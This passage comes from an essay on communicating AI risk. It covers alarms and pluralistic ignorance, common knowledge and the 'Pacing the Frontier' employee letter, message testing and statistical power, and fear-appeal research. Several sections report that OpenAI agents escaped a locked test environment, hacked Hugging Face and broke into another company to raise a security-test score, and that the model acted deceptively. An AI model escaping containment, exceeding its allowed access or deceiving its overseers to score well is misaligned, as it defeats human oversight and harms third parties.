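Grace agrees with about half of this. She tentatively accepts that people take fewer precautions when others are watching, and she has no firm view on whether there will be an alarm for AI. But she argues that alarms do not work as Yudkowsky describes and that people rarely need one.

Her argument starts with evidence that alarms often fail to get groups to leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an added alarm, people sitting with actors still stayed put. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily once a person in a vest told them to go. These results undermine the idea that an alarm makes leaving socially safe. If people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure the others think leaving is acceptable.

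Grace then looks for other ways alarms might help. They wake people who are asleep and make a noise nobody wants to sit through. In schools and dormitories they signal that an authority expects people to leave. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement. Most of these can work partially and for one person at a time, whereas Yudkowsky's alarm has to free everyone at once. By 2021 people worried about AI already had some things to point to, such as surveys in which researchers said there was a real chance of disaster.

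Grace next considers how people respond to dangers that have no alarm. In a possible fire, for example, someone casually asks whether anyone can smell something, another person agrees, and a third goes to look. Concern rises or falls as people compare impressions. Whoever leaves first stakes their reputation on there being a fire, which makes leaving less embarrassing for the next person. Eventually the worried people form their own group, which others can join without standing out much. Grace thinks concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew roughly like this, from a few worried people and without a single decisive event.

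Finally, she doubts that fear of embarrassment is the main cause of the silence in the smoke experiment. The students said they did not believe there was a fire, but she gives this little weight because people may misread their own motives. She gives more weight to the seizure study, where people responded more slowly in company even when nobody could see their reactions. She also lists many things people hesitate to do even though nobody would see them as signs of fear, such as correcting a professor's equation or wearing a cape in public. This suggests a wider reluctance to differ from those around us. The mistake may also lie with the person alone, who has less information than a group of three and may be too easily alarmed.

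Parts of Grace's case have little support. Her evidence on alarms is mostly film clips, tweets and her own guesses, as she acknowledges for much of it. Her historical examples show that worry can build without an alarm, but they don't show that it usually builds fast enough. Grace herself says the usual process does not look obviously up to the challenge. So the two mainly disagree about how fast worry builds, and about whether someone who is unsure should act now or keep watching for signs while correcting for a bias towards calm.

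The Hugging Face hack has since occurred and could have served as an alarm about AI. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and later said it might have to pace AI development. But the investor who coaches start-up executives still found them dismissive in September. The event moved some people, as Grace would expect, but did not settle the matter for everyone, as Yudkowsky predicted.

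### Knowing what others know

*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. Yudkowsky uses the term for the smoke-filled room, but the interviews suggest that many students talked themselves out of the worry instead of hiding it. A speaker therefore has to give such people a reason to reconsider, whereas people who hide a worry need to learn that others share it.

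Climate researchers separate *first-order beliefs*, which are what people think, from *second-order beliefs*, which are what they think others think. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) uses the same distinction. A pollster has to measure both to detect pluralistic ignorance. If 60% of a company's staff are worried about a product but the average employee guesses that 20% are, the staff underestimate how many colleagues share the worry, which is pluralistic ignorance. If the average guess is also 60% and the staff still stay quiet, their silence has another cause.

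Quinnipiac, Politico and Ipsos asked people only for their own views in their polls on AI and extinction. The results show that worry is common, but not whether worried people think they are alone. The same evidence is missing for AI researchers, company staff and officials. An insider's impression that everyone is privately terrified is a belief about what others think, and it may be wrong in either direction.

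Correcting such a mistake may not be enough to make people act. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* describes an experiment that gave people figures on how others viewed or acted on climate change. The three groups did not clearly differ in how much they donated. The lead researcher, Kevin Tiede, concluded that telling people how many others support action is probably not enough, but said that more time and a choice of charity might have changed the result. People can also donate alone, and information about others should matter more where acting alone is risky, as it often is for an employee who criticises an employer.

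In those cases, a public statement can change behaviour without telling anyone a new fact, because it can create *common knowledge*. On the standard definition, a group has common knowledge of something when each member knows it, each knows that each knows it, and so on without end. *Common knowledge and its limits* (Nagel, 2024) sets out this definition before proposing an alternative.

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, both think a product launch should wait. If both object at a meeting, each gains 2 units of satisfaction. If only one objects, that person loses 4 by looking disloyal. Ana does best to object only if she thinks Ben is more than two-thirds likely to join her, because at two-thirds her expected gain (2 × ⅔) equals her expected loss (4 × ⅓). The same is true for Ben.

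A friend now tells each of them privately that the other agrees. Ana knows Ben's opinion, but she does not know that he has heard hers. He may expect to be alone and stay quiet, so she puts the chance that he will speak at one half and says nothing. Ben reasons the same way. Then the friend repeats it over lunch with both of them at the table. Each now knows that the other knows, though neither has learned anything new about the launch or the other's opinion. As a result, each can put the chance that the other will speak above two-thirds. They might still both stay silent, because silence remains an equilibrium, but they have lost a good reason to doubt each other.

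### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

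In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers that day. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Jacob Coxon, who had not yet resigned.

Some signers described their purpose in terms of common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies in China and the US see that the others also want to slow down. Staff at rival firms are in much the same position as Ana and Ben. An Anthropic researcher may have long suspected that people at OpenAI were worried,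 but when the list of signers is public, both sides can see it and know that the other has seen it too.

Signing together also lowers each person's risk. Suppose a company would punish up to five critics, chosen at random. A lone critic would certainly be punished, but each of 1,000 signers would face a 0.5% risk. Real employers do not choose at random, and the best-known signers are the most exposed. But in this case the best-known signers included people who run the companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the effort, so ordinary employees were unlikely to seem disloyal for signing. Still, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's signers, withheld their names, so many of them apparently saw some reason for caution.

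So many names were on the list on the first day that the organisers probably collected them before publishing any, so that nobody had to go first. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 in a post on 2 August, so about 86% of those signatures were there at the start. In the first five days, the published list did not set off a long chain of people signing because others had.

The easier it is to sign a statement, the weaker a signature is as evidence of sincerity. Critics accused the signers of "Pacing The Frontier" of seeking rules that would protect their employers or of advertising the power of their products. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he agreed with the statement and believes every signer he knows is sincere. That may well be true, but a sceptic has only his word for it. A signature is stronger evidence when the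 signer's employer may not welcome it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes a letter in which nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on AI. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating with the military at the time.

A joint letter can also say only what all its signers will accept. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the organisers for asking for preparation instead of a slowdown, for saying "pace" instead of "pause", and for not spelling out the danger to human survival. He thought stronger wording would have lost signers. Nate Soares complained that the letter understated the danger. He thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems while signers meant the end of humanity.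 Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, and defended it.

The signers' comments show how much they disagreed. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly planned attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted careful planning. The letter made it common knowledge that all of them want the option to slow down. Anyone who cites it as proof that 1,134 insiders expect a catastrophe is going beyond what they signed.

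Not signing is even harder to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared early signatures with employee numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% overall. The other 96% include people who disagreed, were afraid to sign, wanted stronger wording or had not yet seen the letter. Some may have thought one more name would make no difference, which would be another example of diffusion of responsibility.

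### Before speaking

Someone who wants to know why colleagues are silent should ask them one at a time, before giving an opinion, what they think and what they believe most people there think. An anonymous survey can do the same in a large organisation. If many are worried and most believe they are alone, publishing the results may help more than another argument about AI, and nobody has to reveal their own view. If few are worried, the silence reflects what people think, and the speaker needs better evidence or should consider that colleagues may be right. If colleagues share the worry but assume that the safety team will deal with the problem, the speaker should ask a particular person to take it on.

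Before deciding whether to speak, it helps to list the risks. A person might lose pay, shares, a visa, a manager's goodwill or a reputation for good judgement, or might breach a confidentiality agreement. Some of the consequences would be permanent, and others would mean only an awkward week. Staying silent has consequences too, because other people can take it as a sign that nothing is wrong. In the smoke experiment's groups of three, each student who sat still gave the other two a reason to think the smoke was harmless.

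For most people who have a worry but don't know who shares it, a private conversation is the best start. It risks little, and the speaker may learn that the worry has a good answer. The speaker may also find an ally, and Grace suspects that one companion is often enough to get someone to speak. Two people can also agree in advance on what would make them act, such as going to management if a model disables its monitoring. Grace points out that a commitment like this shows less fear than a sudden reaction does, and it gives both people a reason to act that does not depend on how they feel on the day. But concerns spread slowly through private conversations, and most people remain unaware of how many others agree.

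A joint letter suits a group whose members already agree on a request and would be exposed if they made it alone. The organisers should settle the request before collecting signatures. If the members can agree only on wording that leaves out what worries them, a clearer letter from a smaller group may do more good.

Speaking publicly and alone makes most sense when the speaker knows something that others don't, when there is no time to gather a group, or when any joint statement would leave out the main point. It usually requires the most sacrifice, although that sacrifice can make the speaker more believable. The speaker should first check whether a colleague, a board member or a regulator could act on the same information, since a public statement is hard to take back.

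## Which danger to talk about

Campaigners who want stricter rules for AI disagree about which danger to mention first. Some start with human extinction, because it worries them most and because some of the measures they want make little sense without that risk. Others start with harms that listeners already recognise, such as lost jobs or chatbots that endanger children, and bring up catastrophe later or not at all. Both camps cite evidence, but most of it is weaker than they think.

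### The case for each opening

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for beginning with nearer harms, although they also want protection against catastrophe. They assume that politicians rarely defy a powerful industry over an issue voters rank low. They think three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced a mass movement partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because the danger has no connection with anyone's own experience. Anger about nearer harms could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help protect against catastrophe.

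The last step is the weakest, as they acknowledge, because legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Their evidence that extinction warnings had failed came partly from Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were rare, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. A year later, extinction warnings were getting hundreds of millions of views, so lack of attention is now less of an obstacle.

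It is also unclear whether a danger has to feel personal to worry people. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research, found that people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which people were told that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who heard the nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed.

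Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI takes the opposite view, at least about politicians. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he urges organisations to make sure their staff mention extinction when they meet politicians, and says people who advised ControlAI to focus on "current issues" were wrong. In little more than a year, the group had briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A reader replied in a comment on the essay that signatures from members of parliament are poor evidence that the approach works.

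Lawmakers who agree to a meeting may be more open to the subject, and ControlAI did not brief a comparable group about jobs instead. But the signatures do show that a campaigner can bring up extinction with a politician without ending the conversation. Self-selection also affects *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people who attended a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median p(doom) afterwards was 70%, far above what most polls of the public would suggest. People who choose to attend a talk about such a book are unusual, so a speaker can't expect that figure from other audiences.

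Another risk of naming the largest danger is that people will repeat the warning without the remedy. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) gives the example of "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation". People may shorten this to "superintelligence is coming", which may excite investors. This is a plausible guess, but the study did not measure it.

### Choosing the best and worst message

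Campaigners who favour talking about nearer harms most often quote Trippenbach and colleagues' own message test. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time. This method, called *maximum difference scaling* or MaxDiff, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they may give everything a high score.

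The message about jobs scored highest, and the three about children also did well, with little difference between them. The message about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and the one about existential risk scored lowest overall. The paper's abstract says existential risk came last in every demographic group, but it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

With 60 message views per person, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain large gaps between messages. The theme scores are less reliable because each is based on only three messages. One mental-health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. Without it, the average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Three other messages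 about extinction might also have scored better or worse than the ones tested.

The larger problem is that the scores are relative. People had to pick the most and least compelling message from each set of four, even if they found all 18 moving or all 18 dull. Suppose the jobs message would get six people in a hundred to phone their representative and the extinction message would get five. The jobs message could still win by a wide margin if everyone preferred it.

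In a test by Trippenbach and colleagues, Americans found messages about jobs and children more compelling than the other messages on the list. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician, but they did not observe whether anyone did so, or measure whether anyone's beliefs about AI changed. The test therefore does not support the claim in *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that these messages "mobilised best".

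The message that people rate as most effective may not be the one that changes the most minds. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which combined 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. That is a fair-sized correlation, but it can arise because people who like a message also tend to agree with it. Suppose two messages both persuade the people who like them, but the more popular one appeals mainly to people who already agreed. The more popular message would get better ratings but change fewer minds.

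Evidence from real petitions also suggests caution. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared 203 petitions written before the platform offered an AI writing tool with 214 written afterwards. The later petitions got higher ratings for persuasiveness, but the tool did not improve petitions' results.

Changing what people think is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Conversations full of facts changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment,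 the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05. With so few versions, a true correlation as high as 0.5 would be compatible with that result, but anyone who wants signatures should still measure signing directly rather than infer it from attitudes.

### What happened to a warning about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether a message about jobs mobilises people. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement in which an invented politician said that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic or a balanced statement, and a control group read none. Everyone then said whether they would sign one of three petitions and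 whether politicians should intervene.

The gloomy statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by about three points. Overall, almost 43% of participants said they would sign, and about 3% did. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effect on demand for intervention had disappeared.

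The experiment didn't include an extinction message, so it doesn't show whether warnings about extinction work better than warnings about jobs. It shows that a warning about jobs can change opinions for a while without moving people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues describe focus groups that suggest a reason. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the threat to politics.

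Another popular result comes from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). The polling firm tested more than 1,000 political videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos that attacked corporations for replacing workers with AI and promised guaranteed jobs and incomes increased support for the Democratic Party more than videos on other topics did. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the document party messaging for this reason. That does not make the experiments wrong, but a campaign that needs Republican votes for a safety law would learn little from them. One sample script is also a poor model for accurate communication, because it begins by saying AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

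### A real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the research firm ran in July and August 2026. In a *dial test*, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The July script used warnings from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

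Engagious calls the effect sizeable but doesn't report its size or the number of participants. The firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The rounds took place weeks apart, so the news had changed as well. Judging by the participants' reactions, the incident probably helped, but those reactions can't show how much.

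A speaker who describes the incident accurately has something better than a forecast. But the incident does not show that a future system could or would kill everyone, so the speaker still has to explain how a hack like this might lead to that.

Engagious recommends that speakers begin with present concerns such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describe the Hugging Face hack, move on to future catastrophe and finish with specific government measures. This script is reasonable but still needs testing, because the firm reports no comparison with any other order.

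### Single victims and single arguments

Speakers are often advised to tell a story about one person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward that tested this advice on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read about a harm such as a deepfake, a dangerous chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the experiment dates from an earlier period of public opinion about AI.

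Both versions increased concern, but stories about one victim increased it slightly more, by 0.06 on the researchers' scale (p = 0.016). Differences in vividness statistically accounted for the gap. One figure caption describes single-victim stories as *less* vivid, but this contradicts the text and appears to be a mistake. The most compelling story was about an imaginary victim of a nerve agent, so a speaker can apparently make a future danger vivid too.

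An effect that small may not lead to anything further. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested vivid personal letters about climate change against a plain factual report. The letters did not significantly change support for climate policies or willingness to donate, and it made no difference whether the imagined writer was the reader's own future child or a stranger.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four quick polls that AI Impacts ran in 2024 to compare eleven arguments about AI risk, with about 570 participants in total. Each participant gave their p(doom), read one of the arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their p(doom) again.

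In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same, though many who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. This suggests that the counterarguments caused the fall in the first poll. But AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the polls may have contributed.

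Speakers would be rash to leave out counterarguments, because most audiences will hear them from someone else. One reader suggested answering each counterargument, which AI Impacts had not tried.

The eleven arguments included a dummy, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most *compelling*, though it was the third worst at raising p(doom), so messages shouldn't be chosen on ratings alone. The argument that experts are worried raised p(doom) least of all. A reader pointed out a likely reason, which is that the argument included 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. The average participant had started at 24%, so a lower estimate from experts was a sensible reason to worry less.

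With about 45 people per argument, though, the polls were too small to establish a ranking.

### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object instead that extinction warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, a claim known as the *distraction hypothesis*. It was already prominent in 2023, when an editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports a stronger version from the researcher Timnit Gebru, who regards the warnings as a diversion by people with heavy investments in AI companies.

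Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts individuals from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about extinction, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

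Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. The margin of error ran from about 0.2 points lower to about 0.4 higher, so the third experiment is compatible with extinction headlines distracting people slightly from present harms, but not with a large effect.

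*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because many critics are talking about institutions, whose time is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on biased hiring software, even if its members worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether funding and regulators' attention are diverted.

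Critics still make the institutional charge. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points to funding, including $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), concern with catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish.

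These facts show that catastrophic risk receives attention and money. To show that it distracts from present harms, critics would also need evidence that those harms would otherwise have received more. Open Philanthropy, for example, might otherwise have spent the $336 million on something unrelated to AI. A researcher could test this by counting hearings, grants and investigations on present harms before and after a burst of extinction warnings, then comparing the change with that in a country where the warnings got less coverage.

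The warnings of September 2026 did not make the public forget about nearer harms. In the Ipsos poll the following month, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. A speaker who mentions extinction therefore need not worry much that listeners will forget about jobs. Someone who sets the agenda for a committee or a foundation should take the charge of distraction more seriously, because one subject can displace another on an agenda.

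### Matching the danger to the request

Much of the dispute over which danger to talk about is easier to settle once speakers know what they are asking for. Participants in Engagious' first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The firm recommends measures including government testing of AI systems and a requirement that companies report incidents. A campaigner who wants such measures can argue for them by citing harms people already accept as real, without first persuading them about extinction.

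A speaker who wants a ban on superintelligence has to explain the catastrophe. Someone who has heard only about lost jobs may reasonably prefer a different remedy. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, people who read the gloomy statement about jobs were more likely than those who read the optimistic one to want a tax on robots. Such a tax might help workers, but it would do little to keep an AI system under human control.

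A speaker can also choose a more immediate harm that has the same cause as the catastrophe. The Hugging Face hack and the feared loss of control both involve AI systems doing what their makers did not intend, and testing before release addresses both. Data centres' electricity use has a much looser link to catastrophe, so people who join a campaign over their electricity bills may leave when the bills fall.

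### How to test a message

Organisations that can afford it should test a message on the audience they want to reach. The studies described so far vary a lot in how well they do this.

| Test | Compared with | Later follow-up | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Other messages on the list | No | Choice of most and least compelling message |
| Engagious | An earlier script, with different wording throughout | No | Reactions in focus groups |
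| Hoes and Gilardi | No headlines, or other headlines | No | Beliefs about AI's harms |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | The same harm told with statistics | No | Concern |
| AI Impacts | A dummy argument | No | p(doom) and ratings |
| Battiston and colleagues | No statement, or other statements | After about two months | Policy views, willingness to sign, total signatures |

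A good test assigns people to messages at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. One group should get no message about AI, because otherwise the researchers can't tell whether the best-performing message helped or merely did less harm than the others. Ideally, that group reads an unrelated message of similar length, which also accounts for the effect of reading something. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested personalised AI scenarios about distant risks, had a placebo group explore what it would be like to meet a celebrity or to see sounds as colours. Another group read a rival message by an expert. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not pick the most flattering result afterwards.

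The test should offer people a real action, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative, and count how many take it. Each group needs its own link so that the researchers can compare the groups' responses. Battiston and colleagues could see how many people signed on Change.org but not which statement the signers had read. The researchers should also question people again some weeks later, since an effect that disappears within two months is little use for a vote six months away.

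The number of people required is larger than most campaigners expect. Suppose 50% of the control group support a law, and the organisation wants to detect a rise to 55%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The second figure is the test's *power*. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, the number needed in each group is roughly

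*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With 0.50 and 0.55, this is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or 1,560. A slightly more exact formula gives 1,565, so about 1,570 people per group is a sensible target. One message and a control group need about 3,140 people, and four messages and a control group need 7,850.

Finding out which of two effective messages works better takes far more people. If a jobs message raises support to 55% and an extinction message raises it to 53%, detecting the two-point gap requires about 9,700 people in each group. Rare actions also require large groups. Detecting a rise in petition signing from 3% to 4% takes about 5,300 people per group. Studies with follow-ups need more people at the start because some drop out. Battiston and colleagues' second survey had about a quarter as many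 people as the first, and at that rate an organisation would have to start with some 6,000 per group to have 1,570 left.

Testing many messages at once can also produce a false winner. If an organisation compares 18 useless messages with a control group, it should expect about one to differ significantly by chance. It should therefore retest the apparent winner on new people before spending money on it.

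Even if one danger persuades people better than the others, its advantage may be small and may not hold elsewhere. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face. The better option typically had only a small advantage, with a correlation of about 0.10, and could well do worse in the next study. Most of the studies weren't about AI, but they give little reason to expect that any one danger will persuade everyone.

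An organisation that can afford only 300 people per group will reliably detect a rise from 50% only if the rise is about 11 percentage points or more, and few messages achieve that. It would do better to spend the money on a dozen long conversations with people from its audience. These can reveal that listeners take "loss of control" to mean losing their jobs, or that they agree with the message but don't know what the speaker wants them to do, though they won't show which message is more persuasive.

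## How much fear and how much hope

After choosing which danger to describe, a speaker has to decide how frightening to make it sound and how much to say about preventing it. Psychologists have studied this choice since the 1950s in experiments on *fear appeals*, messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Most of these experiments concern health, where frightened listeners can often protect themselves by acting alone, such as by getting vaccinated. Nobody can protect themselves from dangerous AI that way, so a speaker can't assume that what works in health messages will work for AI.

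### The threat and the remedy

The leading account of fear appeals is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, listeners first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended action would work and whether they could take it.

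Witte's model divides efficacy into two beliefs. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the recommended act works, and *self-efficacy* is the belief that one can do it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, give an example of each. A statement that vaccination is the best protection against tetanus supports response efficacy. Telling people they can easily reduce the risk of a cyber-attack by logging out and using secure passwords supports self-efficacy.

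Frightened people try to control the danger if they believe in the remedy. If they see no remedy, they try to control their fear instead, which can relieve it but leaves the danger unchanged. Janis and Feshbach described three such reactions in 1953, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*. People may stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message or deciding that the threat is minor.

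Someone who warns about AI may meet all of these reactions. But a listener who has thought the argument through and found it weak may also lose interest or question the speaker's motives, so rejection alone is poor evidence that the listener is afraid.

Efficacy is harder to establish for AI than for tetanus because it depends on what other people do. Suppose a campaigner asks a voter to phone her representative about an AI safety law. She is sure she can make the call, but she thinks the campaign has a 20% chance of getting the law passed, and that the law would have a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. She therefore thinks the whole campaign has a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe, and that her own call adds only a tiny part of that.

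Witte's model predicts that frightening this voter further, without changing her other estimates, will make her more likely to put AI out of her mind. Telling her the call is easy won't help much either, because she already knows that. The campaigner needs to persuade her that enough people will act together and that the law would work. The voter might also make the call for reasons the model leaves out, such as a sense of duty.

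### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals to that date, pooling 248 samples with 27,372 people. It compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The outcome combined whichever of attitudes, intentions and behaviour each experiment had measured.

The overall effect was *d* = 0.29, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the frightened group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

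| Comparison in Tannenbaum and colleagues | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals against a milder message or none | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Fear appeals with a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Fear appeals without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Fear appeals that asked for a one-time act | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Fear appeals that asked for a repeated act | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
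| Highly frightening against moderately frightening messages | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

Fear appeals also worked somewhat better on audiences with more women. Messages without an efficacy statement had a smaller but still positive effect on average, which is evidence against the idea that frightening people without offering a remedy usually backfires. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening had no clear effect in either direction, but that comparison rests on only 21 samples.

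The table's figures for efficacy and one-time acts come from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. The participants' average age was about 23, and researchers measured the outcome on the same day in about four-fifths of the samples. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a middle-aged voter will feel a month later.

Critics doubt that fear has much effect. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, concluded that the evidence doesn't support positive effects of fear appeals. Three of them had earlier pooled only experiments that measured behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín report that the overall effect in that analysis was 0.11, which could have been chance, but that frightening messages did better when efficacy was high. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, replied that fear appeals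 do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Albarracín had also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, so the reply is not independent.

Evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory is scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to the vaccination rate.

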